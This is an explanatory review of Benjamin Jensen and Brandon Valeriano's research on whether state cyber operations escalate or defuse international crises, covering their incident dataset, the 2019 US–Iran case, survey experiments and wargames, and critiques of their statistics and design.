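# Benjamin Jensen's experiments on cyber escalation and crisis decisions

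## The question, the theory and the record of real incidents

Benjamin Jensen directs the Futures Lab at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, and has taught strategy at the Marine Corps University. He and the political scientist Brandon Valeriano study how cyber operations affect international crises. In this work, a cyber operation is one state's intrusion into another's computer networks to spy, harass or do damage. Ryan Maness of the Naval Postgraduate School has worked with them on a dataset of real incidents.

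The question is whether cyber operations cause escalation, meaning a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, especially a move towards military force. Jensen and Valeriano (2019) answered no in *What do we know about cyber escalation?* They also called cyber operations "a valuable escalatory offramp", meaning a response that lets a state act in a crisis without moving closer to war.

### The case for alarm

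Many scholars expected the opposite. They reasoned from the security dilemma, in which one state takes steps to protect itself, a rival becomes alarmed and reacts, and both end up less safe. Cyber operations seem likely to cause this because a tool that lets a spy read a system can often deliver malicious code to it as well. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), a study of a possible crisis between China and the United States, describes two ways this could lead to an attack. A state might correctly detect preparations for a cyber attack and use force first, or it might mistake ordinary spying for such preparations and strike. The worst case involves an intruder in the networks that control nuclear weapons. The article also acknowledges that studies of past incidents, surveys and simulations find little correlation between cyber attacks and escalation.

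Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, think both camps are right, at different times. In calm periods, cyber operations relieve pressure by giving leaders a nonlethal way to act. In an acute crisis, the same operations create more opportunities for provocation and mistakes. Healey and Jervis also doubt that the calm will last. The US Defense Department's central cyber force grew from 25 people in 1998 to at least 6,200 by 2018, and attacks that once looked reckless had become routine.

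Valeriano and Jensen also take the security dilemma seriously. In 2018 US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, adopted a strategy of confronting adversaries continuously and close to their own networks. In their 2019 Cato Institute paper, *The Myth of the Cyber Offense*, Valeriano and Jensen warned that Russia and China would read this as preparation for a first strike. Their claim about off-ramps therefore applies to restrained operations, and mostly to those that respond to someone else's hostile act.

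### The theory of off-ramps

The theory, which Valeriano and Jensen set out most fully in 2022, builds on crisis bargaining, which treats a crisis as a negotiation in which each side hopes to gain something without going to war. Neither side knows how far the other will go. Each tries to show its strength and resolve by moving forces, making threats or imposing sanctions, and each has to interpret the other's moves quickly. Most leaders try to keep their options open and respond to threats roughly in proportion, but rivalry, territorial disputes and misread signals can still lead to war. A crisis is militarized when leaders see high stakes, little time and an increased chance of war.

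In such a bargain a cyber operation is an ambiguous signal. It shows some willingness to act, but the sender can deny it and the effects are usually small and short-lived. Valeriano and Jensen consider this weakness an advantage early in a crisis because the operation takes few resources, achieves little, and leaves both sides free to settle.

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans are less willing to support military retaliation for a cyber attack than for a conventional attack of similar magnitude. Cyber operations also rarely kill anyone directly, so they are less likely to provoke public anger that pushes leaders into a fight. The survey measured opinion in the country under attack, so it bears mainly on how much pressure a rival's leaders would feel to retaliate if they were the target. However, Iranians or Chinese may not react as Americans do.

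The last step uses an idea from economics. Two goods are substitutes if one can replace the other, and complements if they work together, as a printer and toner do. Valeriano and Jensen apply this distinction to the instruments of power, the diplomatic, informational, military and economic means by which states act on one another. A cyber operation is a substitute when a leader uses it instead of, say, a show of naval force, and a complement when the leader combines it with other instruments because it is too weak alone.

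They conclude that cyber operations are weak substitutes, partly because the signal is weak and partly because using a cyber tool risks losing both the tool and the intelligence it helps collect. If a state that is secretly spying in a rival's network uses its access to disrupt something, the rival may notice, close the hole and end the spying. The tool may also become useless against other rivals, or against the same rival later. States therefore hold back their best tools and use less valuable ones, which lowers the risk of escalation but also limits what a cyber operation can achieve.

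Three hypotheses follow:

1. Cyber operations are not prone to escalation.
2. States are more likely to use cyber operations as complements when they consider escalating a crisis.
3. States are more likely to use cyber operations as substitutes when they see no sign of cyber activity by the rival.

The reasoning behind the third is that a rival who is not active in cyberspace seems less able to limit the operation's effects, so a state gains more from the tools it gives up.

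Valeriano and Jensen say that substitution is most attractive against a rival with weaker cyber capabilities, but they also warn that cyber operations are more likely to set off a security dilemma when the target is less capable. States may therefore be most drawn to substitution where it is least safe. The theory is also hard to test on single cases, because a cyber operation without military force can be read as substitution, and one combined with sanctions or bombs can be read as complementarity.

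### Two decades of recorded incidents

The dataset covers pairs of rival states. An entry is usually a whole operation, which may contain thousands of intrusions. The researchers code each operation's aim as espionage, disruption or degradation (damage to the target's systems), rate its severity on a scale that runs up to ten, and record whether the target made a concession.

Valeriano, Jensen and Maness based their 2018 book *Cyber Strategy* on an early version of the dataset, which covers 2000 to 2014 according to Fischerkeller's *What Do We Know about Cyber Operations During Crises?* (2021). The book's main finding was that only 5.7 percent of 192 episodes led to an observable concession. For the Cato paper, Valeriano and Jensen extended the data to 2016 and counted 272 operations, of which 11, or 4 percent, produced even a temporary concession. All 11 also involved other instruments,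 such as diplomacy, sanctions or military threats, which fits the idea that cyber operations need complements. Version 2.0, which the team presented in the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, runs to 2020 and contains 433 incidents. Of these, 2.8 percent produced concessions and 61 percent were espionage.

It is easy to infer too much from the low concession rate. In a review of the book, also titled *Cyber Strategy*, Newsome (2018) pointed out that most attackers want to steal secrets unnoticed, not change the target's behaviour. Newsome also questioned the book's coding, which counts the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures as failed coercion. The hackers demanded that Sony withhold a comedy about killing North Korea's leader, and cinema distributors and then Sony gave way, although the film later came out online.

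The numbers on retaliation are more relevant to escalation. Valeriano and Jensen report that 89 of the 272 operations drew a cyber response within a year, although their table adds up to 88. They class 54 of these responses as low-level, such as defaced websites. Twenty-five of the other 35 were related to American counterstrikes against repeated Russian and Chinese intrusions.

They also write that responses rarely increased in severity, but their own table supports this less firmly than they suggest. Its cells add up to 39 responses as severe as the original operation, 19 milder and 30 more severe. Those 30 are only 11 percent of all operations but about a third of all retaliations. Most of the 30 answered operations at the bottom of the severity scale, and no response reached seven, the score for sustained national damage and deaths.

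The strongest support for the first hypothesis is that, as Healey and Jervis observe, no state is publicly known to have answered another state's cyber attack with military force. The nearest case is an Israeli air strike on a building used by Hamas hackers, but Hamas is not a state, and the building was empty because Israel had given warning.

Evidence of substitution is thinner. The Cato paper cites the standoff after a Turkish fighter shot down a Russian warplane, when a wave of traffic overwhelmed the websites of Turkish state-owned banks and government bodies. The authors consider this preferable to Russian missile strikes on Turkish bases, but the example does not establish that Moscow was seriously considering such strikes.

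*Cyber Operations during the Russo-Ukrainian War*, a 2023 study from Jensen's think tank, CSIS, covers the months before and after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. It used Ukrainian government sources and Microsoft reports to identify 47 Russian cyber incidents between 29 November 2021 and 9 May 2022. Compared with the earlier record, documented intrusions rose by 75 percent but their average severity fell, and Ukraine made no concessions. Disruption made up 57.4 percent of the incidents and espionage 21.3 percent. Only four of the 47 had military targets, and the mix of targets did not change significantly from the prewar years.

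This fits the view that cyber operations are weak instruments that support others. CSIS could not tell whether Russia's operations were weak because Russia chose to hold back or because Ukraine's defences held, with help from companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. The study also suggests that Russia may have had less need for malware because cruise missiles can wreck a power station without it.

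The Ukrainian case provides little evidence that cyber operations offer off-ramps. The sample begins almost three months before the invasion, while Russian troops were massing at the border, and the cyber operations of those months did not avert war. Hours before the ground attack, Russia complemented its invasion with malware that disrupted the Viasat satellite network and cut some 30,000 internet connections across Europe.

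### The Iranian crisis of June 2019

The confrontation between the United States and Iran in the summer of 2019 is the case that Valeriano and Jensen know best and use most. The United States had left the 2015 nuclear agreement the year before and was tightening sanctions. In May and June, sabotage that Washington blamed on Iran damaged several tankers and other commercial ships in the region, and the United States sent ships, bombers and troops. On 20 June, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone worth about $220 million.

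President Trump ordered air strikes on Iran and then cancelled them. He said he did so ten minutes before the attack, after a general estimated that 150 people would die. The United States turned to cyber operations instead. According to press reports, one operation disabled the databases Iran used to track shipping, and another hit the computer systems of its missile forces. Someone, probably the United States, also posted Iranian hacking tools on a public site, where defenders could study them.

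Five days after the loss of the drone, Valeriano and Jensen (2019), in *How cyber operations can help manage crisis escalation with Iran*, described the US cyber response as an off-ramp. The United States had shown resolve and kept its military options open without killing anyone. Iran did not respond with violence, and the immediate danger passed. Healey and Jervis, who usually side with the pessimists, cite the same episode as a clear example of pressure release.

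The timing supports Valeriano and Jensen's theory, but it is harder to say whether the cyber operations caused the de-escalation. Trump said he cancelled the strikes because of the expected death toll of 150 people, and he might have held back even without a cyber option. Washington also imposed new sanctions on Iran's leaders at about the same time, so the cyber operations were not the only alternative to bombing. Valeriano and Jensen count the sanctions as support for their second hypothesis and the absence of air strikes as support for their third. They present the case as a check on whether the theory is plausible, and accept that it cannot rule out other causes of de-escalation.

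The third hypothesis fits the facts badly. It predicts substitution when the rival shows no sign of cyber activity, but Valeriano and Jensen noted that security firms had seen Iranian hacking attempts increase before the drone was lost. In their later account, they stress instead that Iran did not escalate in cyberspace after the American operations and that Washington probably believed it had the advantage there, which is a different condition from the one in the hypothesis.

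The operations may also have looked threatening from Tehran, because disabling missile systems leaves a country more exposed to air attack. Valeriano and Jensen describe them partly as preparation for military action, in case Washington wanted it. Under the theory of the security dilemma, a frightened government might try to pre-empt such action. Iran did not, but one quiet week does not settle how an opponent would perceive such moves, a question Valeriano and Jensen left open in their 2019 article.

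The quiet did not last long. In late December 2019 a rocket attack on a base in Iraq killed an American contractor. The United States bombed Iranian-backed militias, a crowd attacked the American embassy in Baghdad, and on 3 January 2020 an American strike killed Qasem Soleimani, the commander of Iran's Quds Force. Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq and injured more than a hundred soldiers. The crisis ended when Washington chose not to respond. Valeriano and Jensen treat this as a distinct but linked crisis because it came six months after the first. That seems fair to the June operations, which nobody should expect to resolve a forty-year rivalry. But the off-ramp only delayed further conflict, and in their account no cyber operation helped cool the January crisis.

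Later events give some support to both sides. In September 2020 officials told the *New York Times* that Iran's supreme leader was blocking large, direct retaliation against the United States and allowing only cyber activity, a report that Healey and Jervis quote. By that account Iran, rather than the United States, was substituting cyber activity for force. But the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Exploring the Cyber Dimension of the Current U.S.-Iran Crisis* recounts that under President Biden American bombers struck targets in Iraq and Syria while the United States reportedly carried out cyber operations too. In June 2025 American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

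Open war followed on 28 February 2026. *Cyber Escalation Scenarios* (2026), an analysis on a personal website and so a weak source, reports that US Cyber Command disabled Iranian communications and sensor networks before the first strikes landed. More than 60 hacking groups aligned with Iran mobilized within a day. None of this suggests that cyber operations caused the war, so it doesn't contradict the first hypothesis. It is a problem, however, for the idea that cyber operations send a reassuring signal. In 2019 the US used an operation against Iranian military systems instead of an air strike, and in 2026 it used one to prepare for air strikes. Iranian officers would have had little way to tell the two apart when their systems went down.

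### Does the record contain any crises?

Michael Fischerkeller, a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses, accepts much of what the dataset shows. His work with Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett likewise finds that cyber operations below the level of armed conflict have not escalated into crises or wars. But he objects to applying that finding inside a crisis, where stakes, urgency and the fear of war change how people interpret each other.

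Scholars of conventional conflict had met this problem decades earlier, when they realized that many of the disputes in their large dataset of militarized disputes between states were not crises. When J. Joseph Hewitt compared it with a dataset of crises, he found that only 23 percent of the disputes included one. Fischerkeller's *What Do We Know About Cyber Operations During Militarized Crises?*, which the Atlantic Council published in January 2022, puts the corresponding figure for the cyber dataset at zero. If that is right, the dataset can show that everyday hacking does not usually start a crisis, but not what hacking does once a crisis has begun.

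The count of zero is disputable, but reclassifying a case or two would still leave the dataset mainly a record of everyday rivalry. The dataset includes Russia and Georgia, and Russia used cyber attacks during their 2008 war, but Fischerkeller treats war, like everyday rivalry, as a different condition from crisis.

Fischerkeller also disputes the theory's first step. Some officials like cyber operations because their effects can be reversed. In a crisis, Fischerkeller argues, the advantage goes to the side that leaves its opponent the last clear chance to avoid disaster. A reversible operation instead suggests that the sender is looking for a way out, which invites the opponent to push harder. This argument is deductive and rests on no more crises than the dataset does. In June 2019, at least, Iran did not immediately push harder. But Fischerkeller does identify a gap in the theory, which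 explains why a weak signal is comfortable to send but explains much less about how the other side receives it.

Jensen and Valeriano do not seem to have published a direct reply. Their best available answer is the Iranian case, which falls outside the years Fischerkeller examined and meets any reasonable definition of a militarized crisis. But it is only one case, and Iran had no nuclear weapons, so it does not answer Fischerkeller's other point, that nobody has seen cyber operations used in a crisis between two nuclear-armed peers. Jensen and Valeriano looked for evidence on that situation in studies of invented crises, including a 2019 survey in three countries and a game with 400 participants.

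## Survey experiments with members of the public

Before the three-country survey, Jensen studied the question with David Banks of American University. According to Banks's research page, *wargaming research*, there had been no large-scale cyber operations to learn from when they began in 2016, so they wrote two games to generate data. More than 100 military officers and students took part.

### From two games to an online survey

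In Island Intercept, players represented China or the United States in a worsening dispute in the South China Sea. Each turn, they chose from cyber, military and diplomatic action cards, and an umpire rolled a die to decide whether each action worked. Fischerkeller notes that both sides were less aggressive than expected over eight games of three turns each. Players on the Chinese side mostly waited, spied and lobbied. The second game, Netwar, set a government, a paramilitary group, a multinational company and a network of hackers and activists against each other in a weak and corrupt state. Players used cyber tools more freely in Netwar. Government players used them against domestic opponents, and opponents leaked secrets to blackmail the government.

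Banks and Jensen used three typical cyber strategies from the games to design a survey. They presented the interstate crisis to 800 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In The Monkey Cage (2018), a political science blog, they reported that about 52 percent chose to de-escalate, 30 percent chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 percent chose offensive cyber operations. They also surveyed people on the domestic conflict in Netwar. In one round of 800 responses, authoritarian governments escalated to cyber measures 35 percent of the time, and democracies did so 18 percent of the time.

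The interstate result shows that people were reluctant to use offensive cyber operations, not that such operations calm a crisis. Banks and Jensen counted offensive cyber action as the most escalatory of the three choices and described no comparison group without that choice. They also concluded that players tended to try military, economic or diplomatic means before cyber ones. This fits poorly with the idea of cyber operations as an off-ramp, which a leader would take before using force. Banks's page gives a different summary of the same project, in which states prefer to escalate in cyberspace rather than militarily, depending on their relative power.

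### Green, Purple and 2,993 respondents

The survey that Jensen and Valeriano published in 2019 included the missing comparison group. Between December 2018 and January 2019, the polling company YouGov surveyed 1,000 adults each in the United States, Russia and Israel, and 2,993 of the responses were usable. Respondents advised a fictional state, Green, in a crisis with its rival, Purple. Both states had nuclear weapons and roughly equal forces in the region, and they had a territorial dispute and a recent history of crises. The researchers deliberately made the situation prone to escalation, and they invented the countries so that respondents wouldn't think about current events.

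They randomly assigned half the respondents to read about a crisis with a cyber trigger, meaning an apparent cyber operation by the rival. Independently, they assigned half to choose from cyber as well as conventional responses. This produced four groups of about 250 people in each country. Respondents also said whether Green's posture should be to de-escalate, respond in proportion or escalate.

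Escalation was the least popular response in all three countries, chosen by 9.9 percent of Americans, 15.8 percent of Russians and 5.5 percent of Israelis. Among Americans, 51.2 percent wanted a proportional response. Russians were the most likely both to de-escalate (51 percent) and to escalate. Israelis split almost evenly between de-escalation and a proportional response.

Jensen and Valeriano concluded that cyber operations are "not inherently escalatory" and that governments should treat them less like weapons and more like espionage. They called the findings preliminary and suggested that escalation may have been rare because both states had nuclear weapons or because respondents were facing the crisis for the first time.

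### Did the treatments change anything?

Jensen and Valeriano did not check the two treatments separately in print, but their published counts make this possible. The table below adds their figures across the three countries.

| Posture | Cyber response options | No cyber response options | Cyber trigger | No cyber trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De-escalate | 688 (46.0%) | 680 (45.4%) | 681 (45.6%) | 687 (45.9%) |
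| Proportional | 651 (43.5%) | 663 (44.3%) | 657 (43.9%) | 657 (43.9%) |
| Escalate | 156 (10.4%) | 155 (10.3%) | 157 (10.5%) | 154 (10.3%) |
| Total | 1,495 | 1,498 | 1,495 | 1,498 |

Of the 1,495 people who had cyber response options, 156 chose to escalate, compared with 155 of the 1,498 who did not have them. The difference is a tenth of a percentage point, with a margin of error of about 2.2 points.

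Jensen and Valeriano write that responses differed significantly across the treatments, and cite a chi-square value of 108.6. Chi-square measures how far the counts in a table depart from what one would expect if its rows and columns were unrelated. But the nine totals for country and posture produce 108.6 without the treatments, so the test shows that Americans, Russians and Israelis answered differently. The same test applied to the cyber response options gives about 0.16, below the value of about 6 needed for significance at the usual 5 percent level.

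This result seems to count against the fear that cyber options speed up escalation. It doesn't support the claim that they offer an off-ramp, because an off-ramp should have reduced the number of people who escalated. Jensen and Valeriano do report such an effect among Russians, who de-escalated more often with cyber options (267 of 500) than without them (243 of 500), but chance could easily produce that difference.

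(In June 2019, Valeriano and Jensen had reported different totals for the group with cyber options: 764, 620 and 156. These add up to 1,540, although they said that 1,500 people were in the group. The later figures are consistent with each other.)

The order of the questions is a more serious problem. According to Fischerkeller, respondents chose their posture before they saw any response options. If so, the options could not have influenced the posture. The match between 10.4 and 10.3 percent would then show only that random assignment produced two similar groups, so it would not be evidence against acceleration either. Jensen and Valeriano's paper does not state the order, but its tables fit Fischerkeller's description, because respondents picked from a list of responses specific to the posture they had chosen.

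The comparison of cyber triggers avoids this problem because the trigger was part of the scenario. People who read about a cyber incident escalated 10.5 percent of the time, and the others 10.3 percent. Suspected hacking by a nuclear-armed rival during a tense territorial quarrel did not make ordinary people noticeably more aggressive, which is the survey's most useful result for the wider dispute.

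### Substitution, or just a longer list?

The argument that cyber options substitute for conventional ones rests on what people chose after settling on a posture. Americans who wanted a proportional response picked a show of military force 110 times when they had only conventional options, and 66 times when they also had cyber options. Jensen and Valeriano compare this with the summer of 2019, when the United States responded to Iran with a cyber operation.

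But everything else on the list fell too. Respondents could pick several responses, so each percentage in this table, also calculated from the published counts, is the share of those wanting a proportional response who chose that option.

| Response | Americans, without cyber options | Americans, with cyber options | All three countries, without | All three countries, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
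| Show of force | 110 (42%) | 66 (27%) | 243 (37%) | 158 (24%) |
| Sanctions on individuals | 125 (48%) | 88 (36%) | 245 (37%) | 155 (24%) |
| Backchannel warning | 179 (68%) | 144 (59%) | 439 (66%) | 374 (57%) |
| Covert propaganda | 28 (11%) | 19 (8%) | 119 (18%) | 84 (13%) |

A longer list could cause this by itself, because new options of any kind draw some choices away from the old ones. Among Americans, the show of force fell furthest, but across the three countries sanctions fell just as far. If cyber options were replacing military force in particular, the show of force should have fallen further than sanctions.

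The study also marks many counts as higher or lower than expected, but these marks compare countries with each other. They do not test whether people behaved differently once they had cyber options, so they are not evidence for the authors' claim that Israelis with those options used backchannel warnings more. The number who used them went from 160 to 158, and it also fell as a share of the Israelis who wanted a proportional response.

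The same thing happened among people who wanted to de-escalate. With cyber options on the list, public calls for diplomatic talks fell from 569 to 518 across the three countries, and military pullbacks fell from 240 to 194. If the drop in shows of force means that cyber options replaced force, then these drops mean that cyber options also replaced peace talks and withdrawals. It would be more cautious to draw neither conclusion. The researchers could have separated the two explanations by giving the comparison group an equally long list with four extra conventional responses.

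Substitution looks somewhat stronger among the few who wanted to escalate. Across the three countries, 44 of 155 chose limited military strikes when they had no cyber options, and 22 of 156 did when they had them. Most of the drop came from the American samples, where the number fell from 19 to 7. In the Israeli samples it barely changed, from 10 to 9. The longer list of options could also explain part of the drop, and the numbers are small.

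The cyber options these people chose instead were not obviously safer. The list for escalation included attacks on critical infrastructure, on the rival's economy and on the systems that command its nuclear weapons. Forty-two of the 156 (27%) chose the attack on nuclear command, including 24 of the 77 Russians who wanted to escalate. This scenario worries the pessimists most. Replacing a limited air strike with an attack on nuclear command would be substitution in the economist's sense, but it would be unlikely to help end a crisis.

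The published tables also do not test the third hypothesis, that states substitute when they see no cyber activity by the rival, because the tables combine respondents who read about a cyber trigger with those who did not.

### Who decides what counts as de-escalation?

Fischerkeller also objects that the researchers decided in advance which responses were de-escalatory, proportional or escalatory. When people who already wanted to calm things down chose a cyber response labelled de-escalatory, their choice showed what they wanted but not whether the response would work. To find out whether a response calms a crisis, Fischerkeller argues, a study has to examine what happens after someone chooses it, but in this survey Purple never replied.

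The content of the lists strengthens the objection. The four cyber options for de-escalation were a public call to limit offensive cyber operations, a warning about the risk of cyber escalation, work with social media firms to remove propaganda, and work with industry to harden networks. None of these is a cyber operation, since none involves breaking into anyone's computers. They may well be sensible in a crisis, but their popularity does not show whether cyber operations can help de-escalate one.

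The proportional list is similar. The most popular option was to increase cyber defences, which 363 of 651 people chose. Another 238 chose to signal the risk of cyber-enabled economic warfare, which is a threat. The only two of the four options that involved hostile action online were defacing websites, which 54 people chose, and planting stories on social media to discredit the rival, which 60 chose. None of the options resembles the American operations against Iran in June 2019, which disabled military systems.

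Fischerkeller writes in his summary that people who wanted to escalate tended not to use the cyber options, but in the published figures the 156 escalators who had those options made 155 cyber choices and 141 conventional ones. This pattern is compatible with the second hypothesis, that states use cyber operations as complements when they escalate. It does not confirm the hypothesis, because the tables do not show how many people combined the two kinds of response.

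### How the target might react

Kreps and Schneider, whose work Valeriano and Jensen's theory draws on, studied how people respond when their own country is the victim. They explain in Good Authority, a political science site, that they recruited almost 1,100 Americans through Mechanical Turk. Each read about an attack on critical infrastructure in the United States. Kreps and Schneider varied whether it was a cyberattack, an air strike or a nuclear attack, and how bad the consequences were, so that they could compare attacks that did similar damage by different means.

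When the attack killed thousands of Americans, 42 percent of respondents supported retaliatory air strikes after a cyber attack, 55 percent after a conventional attack and 62 percent after a nuclear one. Kreps and Schneider offer several possible reasons for the lower support after a cyber attack. People may be unable to imagine a cyber attack that deadly, since none has happened. The attacker is also harder to identify, the deaths might come days later as power or water failed, and there are no explosions to frighten people.

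This design avoids the problem of the longer list and addresses how the public reacts to an attack, which the Green and Purple survey left out. The result supports Valeriano and Jensen's point about domestic pressure to retaliate, but two in five people still favoured bombing despite the 13-point gap between cyber and conventional attacks. A sudden attack that kills thousands is also very different from a small operation in an ongoing crisis.

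Fischerkeller draws a different lesson from the same research. Respondents were far more reluctant to retaliate by the same means for a cyber attack on a power plant than for an attack by other means. He thinks this suggests that people regard cyber operations as different in kind and perhaps riskier in a crisis. The two readings are compatible, because the public may hesitate both to launch a cyber attack and to bomb someone for launching one. But hesitation to launch cyber attacks makes them a less attractive substitute, even if they are safer because the public hesitates to answer them with bombs.

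It is also uncertain whether the use of cyber means explains the gap. Hedgecock and Sukin (2023), in *Responding to uncertainty*, argue from another survey experiment that covertness, meaning how certain the victim is about who was responsible and when that becomes known, matters more than the means of an attack or the damage it does. If they are right, cyber attacks may draw milder reactions largely because they are usually harder to attribute. That advantage would shrink in an open confrontation. For example, Iran had little reason to doubt who was responsible when American cyber operations hit its missile forces soon after it had shot down an American drone.

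A newer survey comes closer to measuring substitution for force. In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) report a conjoint experiment from January 2023. They asked 1,046 American adults to judge military strikes whose weapon, expected civilian casualties and chance of success varied at random. Casualties had the largest effect on support, but the weapon mattered even when casualties and effectiveness were held constant. Respondents liked cyber attacks best, followed by conventional strikes, cluster munitions, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, in that order. They often supported a strike with a weapon they preferred over one that was more effective or would kill fewer people.

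Every strike had the same set of features, so the length of a list does not explain the preference. This is better evidence than the fall from 110 to 66 that Americans would accept a cyber attack in place of a bombing raid. The experiment compared ways of striking, so it does not show that they would choose a cyber attack over sanctions or talks. The respondents were judging weapons for their own side to use, so their ranking is better evidence of how much ordering a cyber attack would hurt an American president politically than of how the targeted government would respond.

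## Wargame experiments with students, officers and officials

Few of the people in these surveys would ever advise a government in a crisis. *De-escalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology* (Valeriano and Jensen, 2022) reports a game with 400 participants who were closer to that work. They included 213 students in advanced politics courses, 100 members of the military (most often majors), 40 government employees in foreign policy posts and 19 people from international business. The other 28 gave no occupation. About three-quarters of the participants were US citizens.

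### How the game worked

Small teams met in live sessions and received packets that resembled briefing papers for the US National Security Council, where the president's senior advisers discuss foreign policy. Former council staff advised on the format. The packets described a growing crisis between Green and Purple, the nuclear-armed rivals from the three-country survey. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups of 100, one for each combination of having or lacking a cyber trigger and cyber response options.

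Participants stated a posture and then recommended three responses from a menu. The basic menu had 24 options, six for each of the four instruments of power, ranging from de-escalatory to escalatory. Groups with cyber response options saw six more for each instrument, 48 in total. The researchers gave each cyber option the same severity rating as a conventional counterpart and added up the ratings of a participant's choices to get an escalation score.

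The game's menu fixes two weaknesses of the survey. Players could choose any response on the menu, while survey respondents saw only those that matched their posture. The cyber options also doubled the number of responses at every level of severity, so the longer menu would not lower the average score of someone choosing at random.

### Milder choices with cyber options

Each group had 100 people, so the counts in this table are also percentages. The table omits the few participants who were unsure of their posture.

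| Cyber trigger | Cyber response options | De-escalate | Proportional | Escalate | Above-average escalation score | At least one response rated above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 41 | 51 | 5 | 29 | 35 |
| Yes | No | 44 | 46 | 3 | 48 | 50 |
| No | Yes | 57 | 35 | 7 | 30 | 21 |
| No | No | 28 | 67 | 5 | 41 | 48 |

The strongest result is that participants with cyber response options chose less escalatory responses. Of the 200 participants with these options, 59 had an above-average escalation score, compared with 89 of the 200 without them. The gap is 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9 points. On a second measure, 56 participants with cyber options chose at least one response rated above 3, compared with 98 without them, a gap of 21 points. The margin of error assumes that participants answered independently. Valeriano and Jensen do not say whether teammates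 talked before answering, and if they did, the true margin is wider.

The reason cyber options had this effect is less clear. Replacing a show of force with an equally rated cyber operation would leave the escalation score unchanged, so participants must have moved to responses with lower ratings. Perhaps mild cyber operations appealed to them as a way to act without doing anything drastic, as the theory of off-ramps predicts. But every participant had to choose three responses. Someone who wanted three mild ones had twice as many to pick from on the longer menu, and might have settled for something harsher on the shorter one. Giving the comparison groups twenty-four extra conventional responses would have distinguished between these explanations.

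The result also depends on the ratings. Nina Kollars and Benjamin Schechter argue in the Atlantic Council's *Pathologies of Obfuscation* (2021) that wargame designers have no agreed way to represent cyber weapons or quantify their effects, because companies and governments hold the data separately and often keep them secret. They recommend that designers state their assumptions openly. Valeriano and Jensen do, but a rival might not agree that the two responses in each pair are equally severe.

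### A puzzling gap in posture

Valeriano and Jensen give more weight to posture, which they consider a better measure of attitudes than the escalation score. When there was no cyber trigger, 57 participants with cyber response options wanted to de-escalate, compared with 28 participants without them. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large among 200 independent answers. But with a cyber trigger, the figures were 41 and 44, so the apparent benefit of cyber options disappeared.

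The timing problem that Fischerkeller found in the survey also arises here. Valeriano and Jensen describe posture as the participant's initial preference, which they could compare with the choices the participant made after reviewing the options. If participants had not yet seen the cyber options when they chose a posture, those options cannot explain the difference between 57 and 28.

The 57–28 gap is weak evidence for off-ramps. Some participants may have looked ahead in their packets, and the groups may have differed by chance, for instance if one had more officers or included a few teams whose members talked each other into the same view. Valeriano and Jensen do not break the groups down by occupation, so readers cannot check whether the groups had a similar mix of people or whether officers and officials behaved like students. The three-country survey, with more than seven times as many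 people, found almost no difference in posture between those with cyber options and those without.

Only 20 participants said they wanted to escalate (12 with cyber options and 8 without), so the game could not detect a modest effect on that preference. Posture was also a poor guide to action, which is another reason to trust the choices more than the postures. 154 participants chose at least one response that the researchers rated above 3, and many of them presumably thought they were responding in proportion.

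### Complements and substitutes in the game

The game does not support the second hypothesis, which predicts that states combine cyber operations with other instruments of power when they escalate. Among the 17 participants who escalated by cyber means, 9 (53 percent) used three instruments, compared with 158 (86 percent) of the other 183 participants with cyber options. Valeriano and Jensen had said that the hypothesis required more combination than expected, but these figures show less. They mark one number in this table as significant, the seven cyber escalators who used exactly two instruments, but do not say explicitly whether the hypothesis held.

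Two flaws in the test make even this negative result hard to interpret. The comparison group of 183 includes 39 people who escalated by conventional means, so the comparison does not separate escalation from restraint. The test also counts a cyber operation against a rival's economy and another against its diplomats as two instruments, so a participant who used only cyber operations could appear to combine instruments.

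The third hypothesis, that substitution is more common when the rival shows no sign of cyber activity, has more support. Without a cyber trigger, 11 of the 21 participants who escalated did so by cyber means (52 percent), compared with 6 of 35 with a trigger (17 percent). But these percentages make the change look larger than it was. The number of cyber escalators rose only from 6 to 11 in every hundred participants, which could be chance. The number who escalated only by conventional means fell from 29 to 10.

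The most common military response that Valeriano and Jensen count as substitution was to compromise the personal data of individual members of the rival's armed forces, through identity theft, fraud or direct messages. They treat this as replacing a public show of force by ships and aircraft that would test the rival's defences. They infer the replacement from the menu of responses, since nobody saw the same participant give up one response for the other. Having cyber options also did not reduce participants' overall use of the military instrument. Of the 200 participants with cyber options, 134 used the instrument in some form, including its cyber versions, compared with 114 of those without.

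Severe cyber operations account for only a small part of the overall effect. In scenarios without a cyber trigger, the number of participants who chose a severe response fell from 48 to 21 when cyber options were available. Most of that drop came from people who chose nothing severe. If they turned to mild cyber operations, that would be good evidence for off-ramps, but the published tables do not show how many of the mild responses were cyber.

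### From weak substitutes to a substitution mechanism

Valeriano and Jensen argued in 2022 that cyber operations were weak substitutes and usually worked better as complements. In *How Cyber Operations can Reduce Escalation Pressures* (*Journal of Peace Research*, 2024), they and Sam Whitt of High Point University gave substitution a larger role, reporting that cyber response options reduced escalatory behaviour "via a substitution mechanism". Participants without those options took more conventional, escalatory actions whether or not the crisis had a cyber trigger.

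This conclusion fits the 2022 game better than the earlier emphasis on complements does. In that game too, participants without cyber options chose harsher responses under both triggers. The two positions are compatible, because a cyber operation can be a poor way to coerce a rival and still keep a leader from doing something more dangerous.

The article's abstract describes evenly matched rivals, randomized cyber triggers and randomized response options, as in the earlier game. With designs this similar, the article is an independent confirmation only if it drew on new participants. If the participants were the same, a similar result would add a different analysis, which is useful but much less persuasive.

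### What other wargames found

Officials behaved very differently in an older set of games. Schneider (2018), in *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons*, compared six crisis games held at the US Naval War College between 2011 and 2016. Each had 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders, who could use any instrument of power. In five of the six, players launched cyber attacks only after using conventional weapons. They were more willing to put forces on nuclear alert than to launch cyber attacks, and some feared that a cyber attack could lead to nuclear war.

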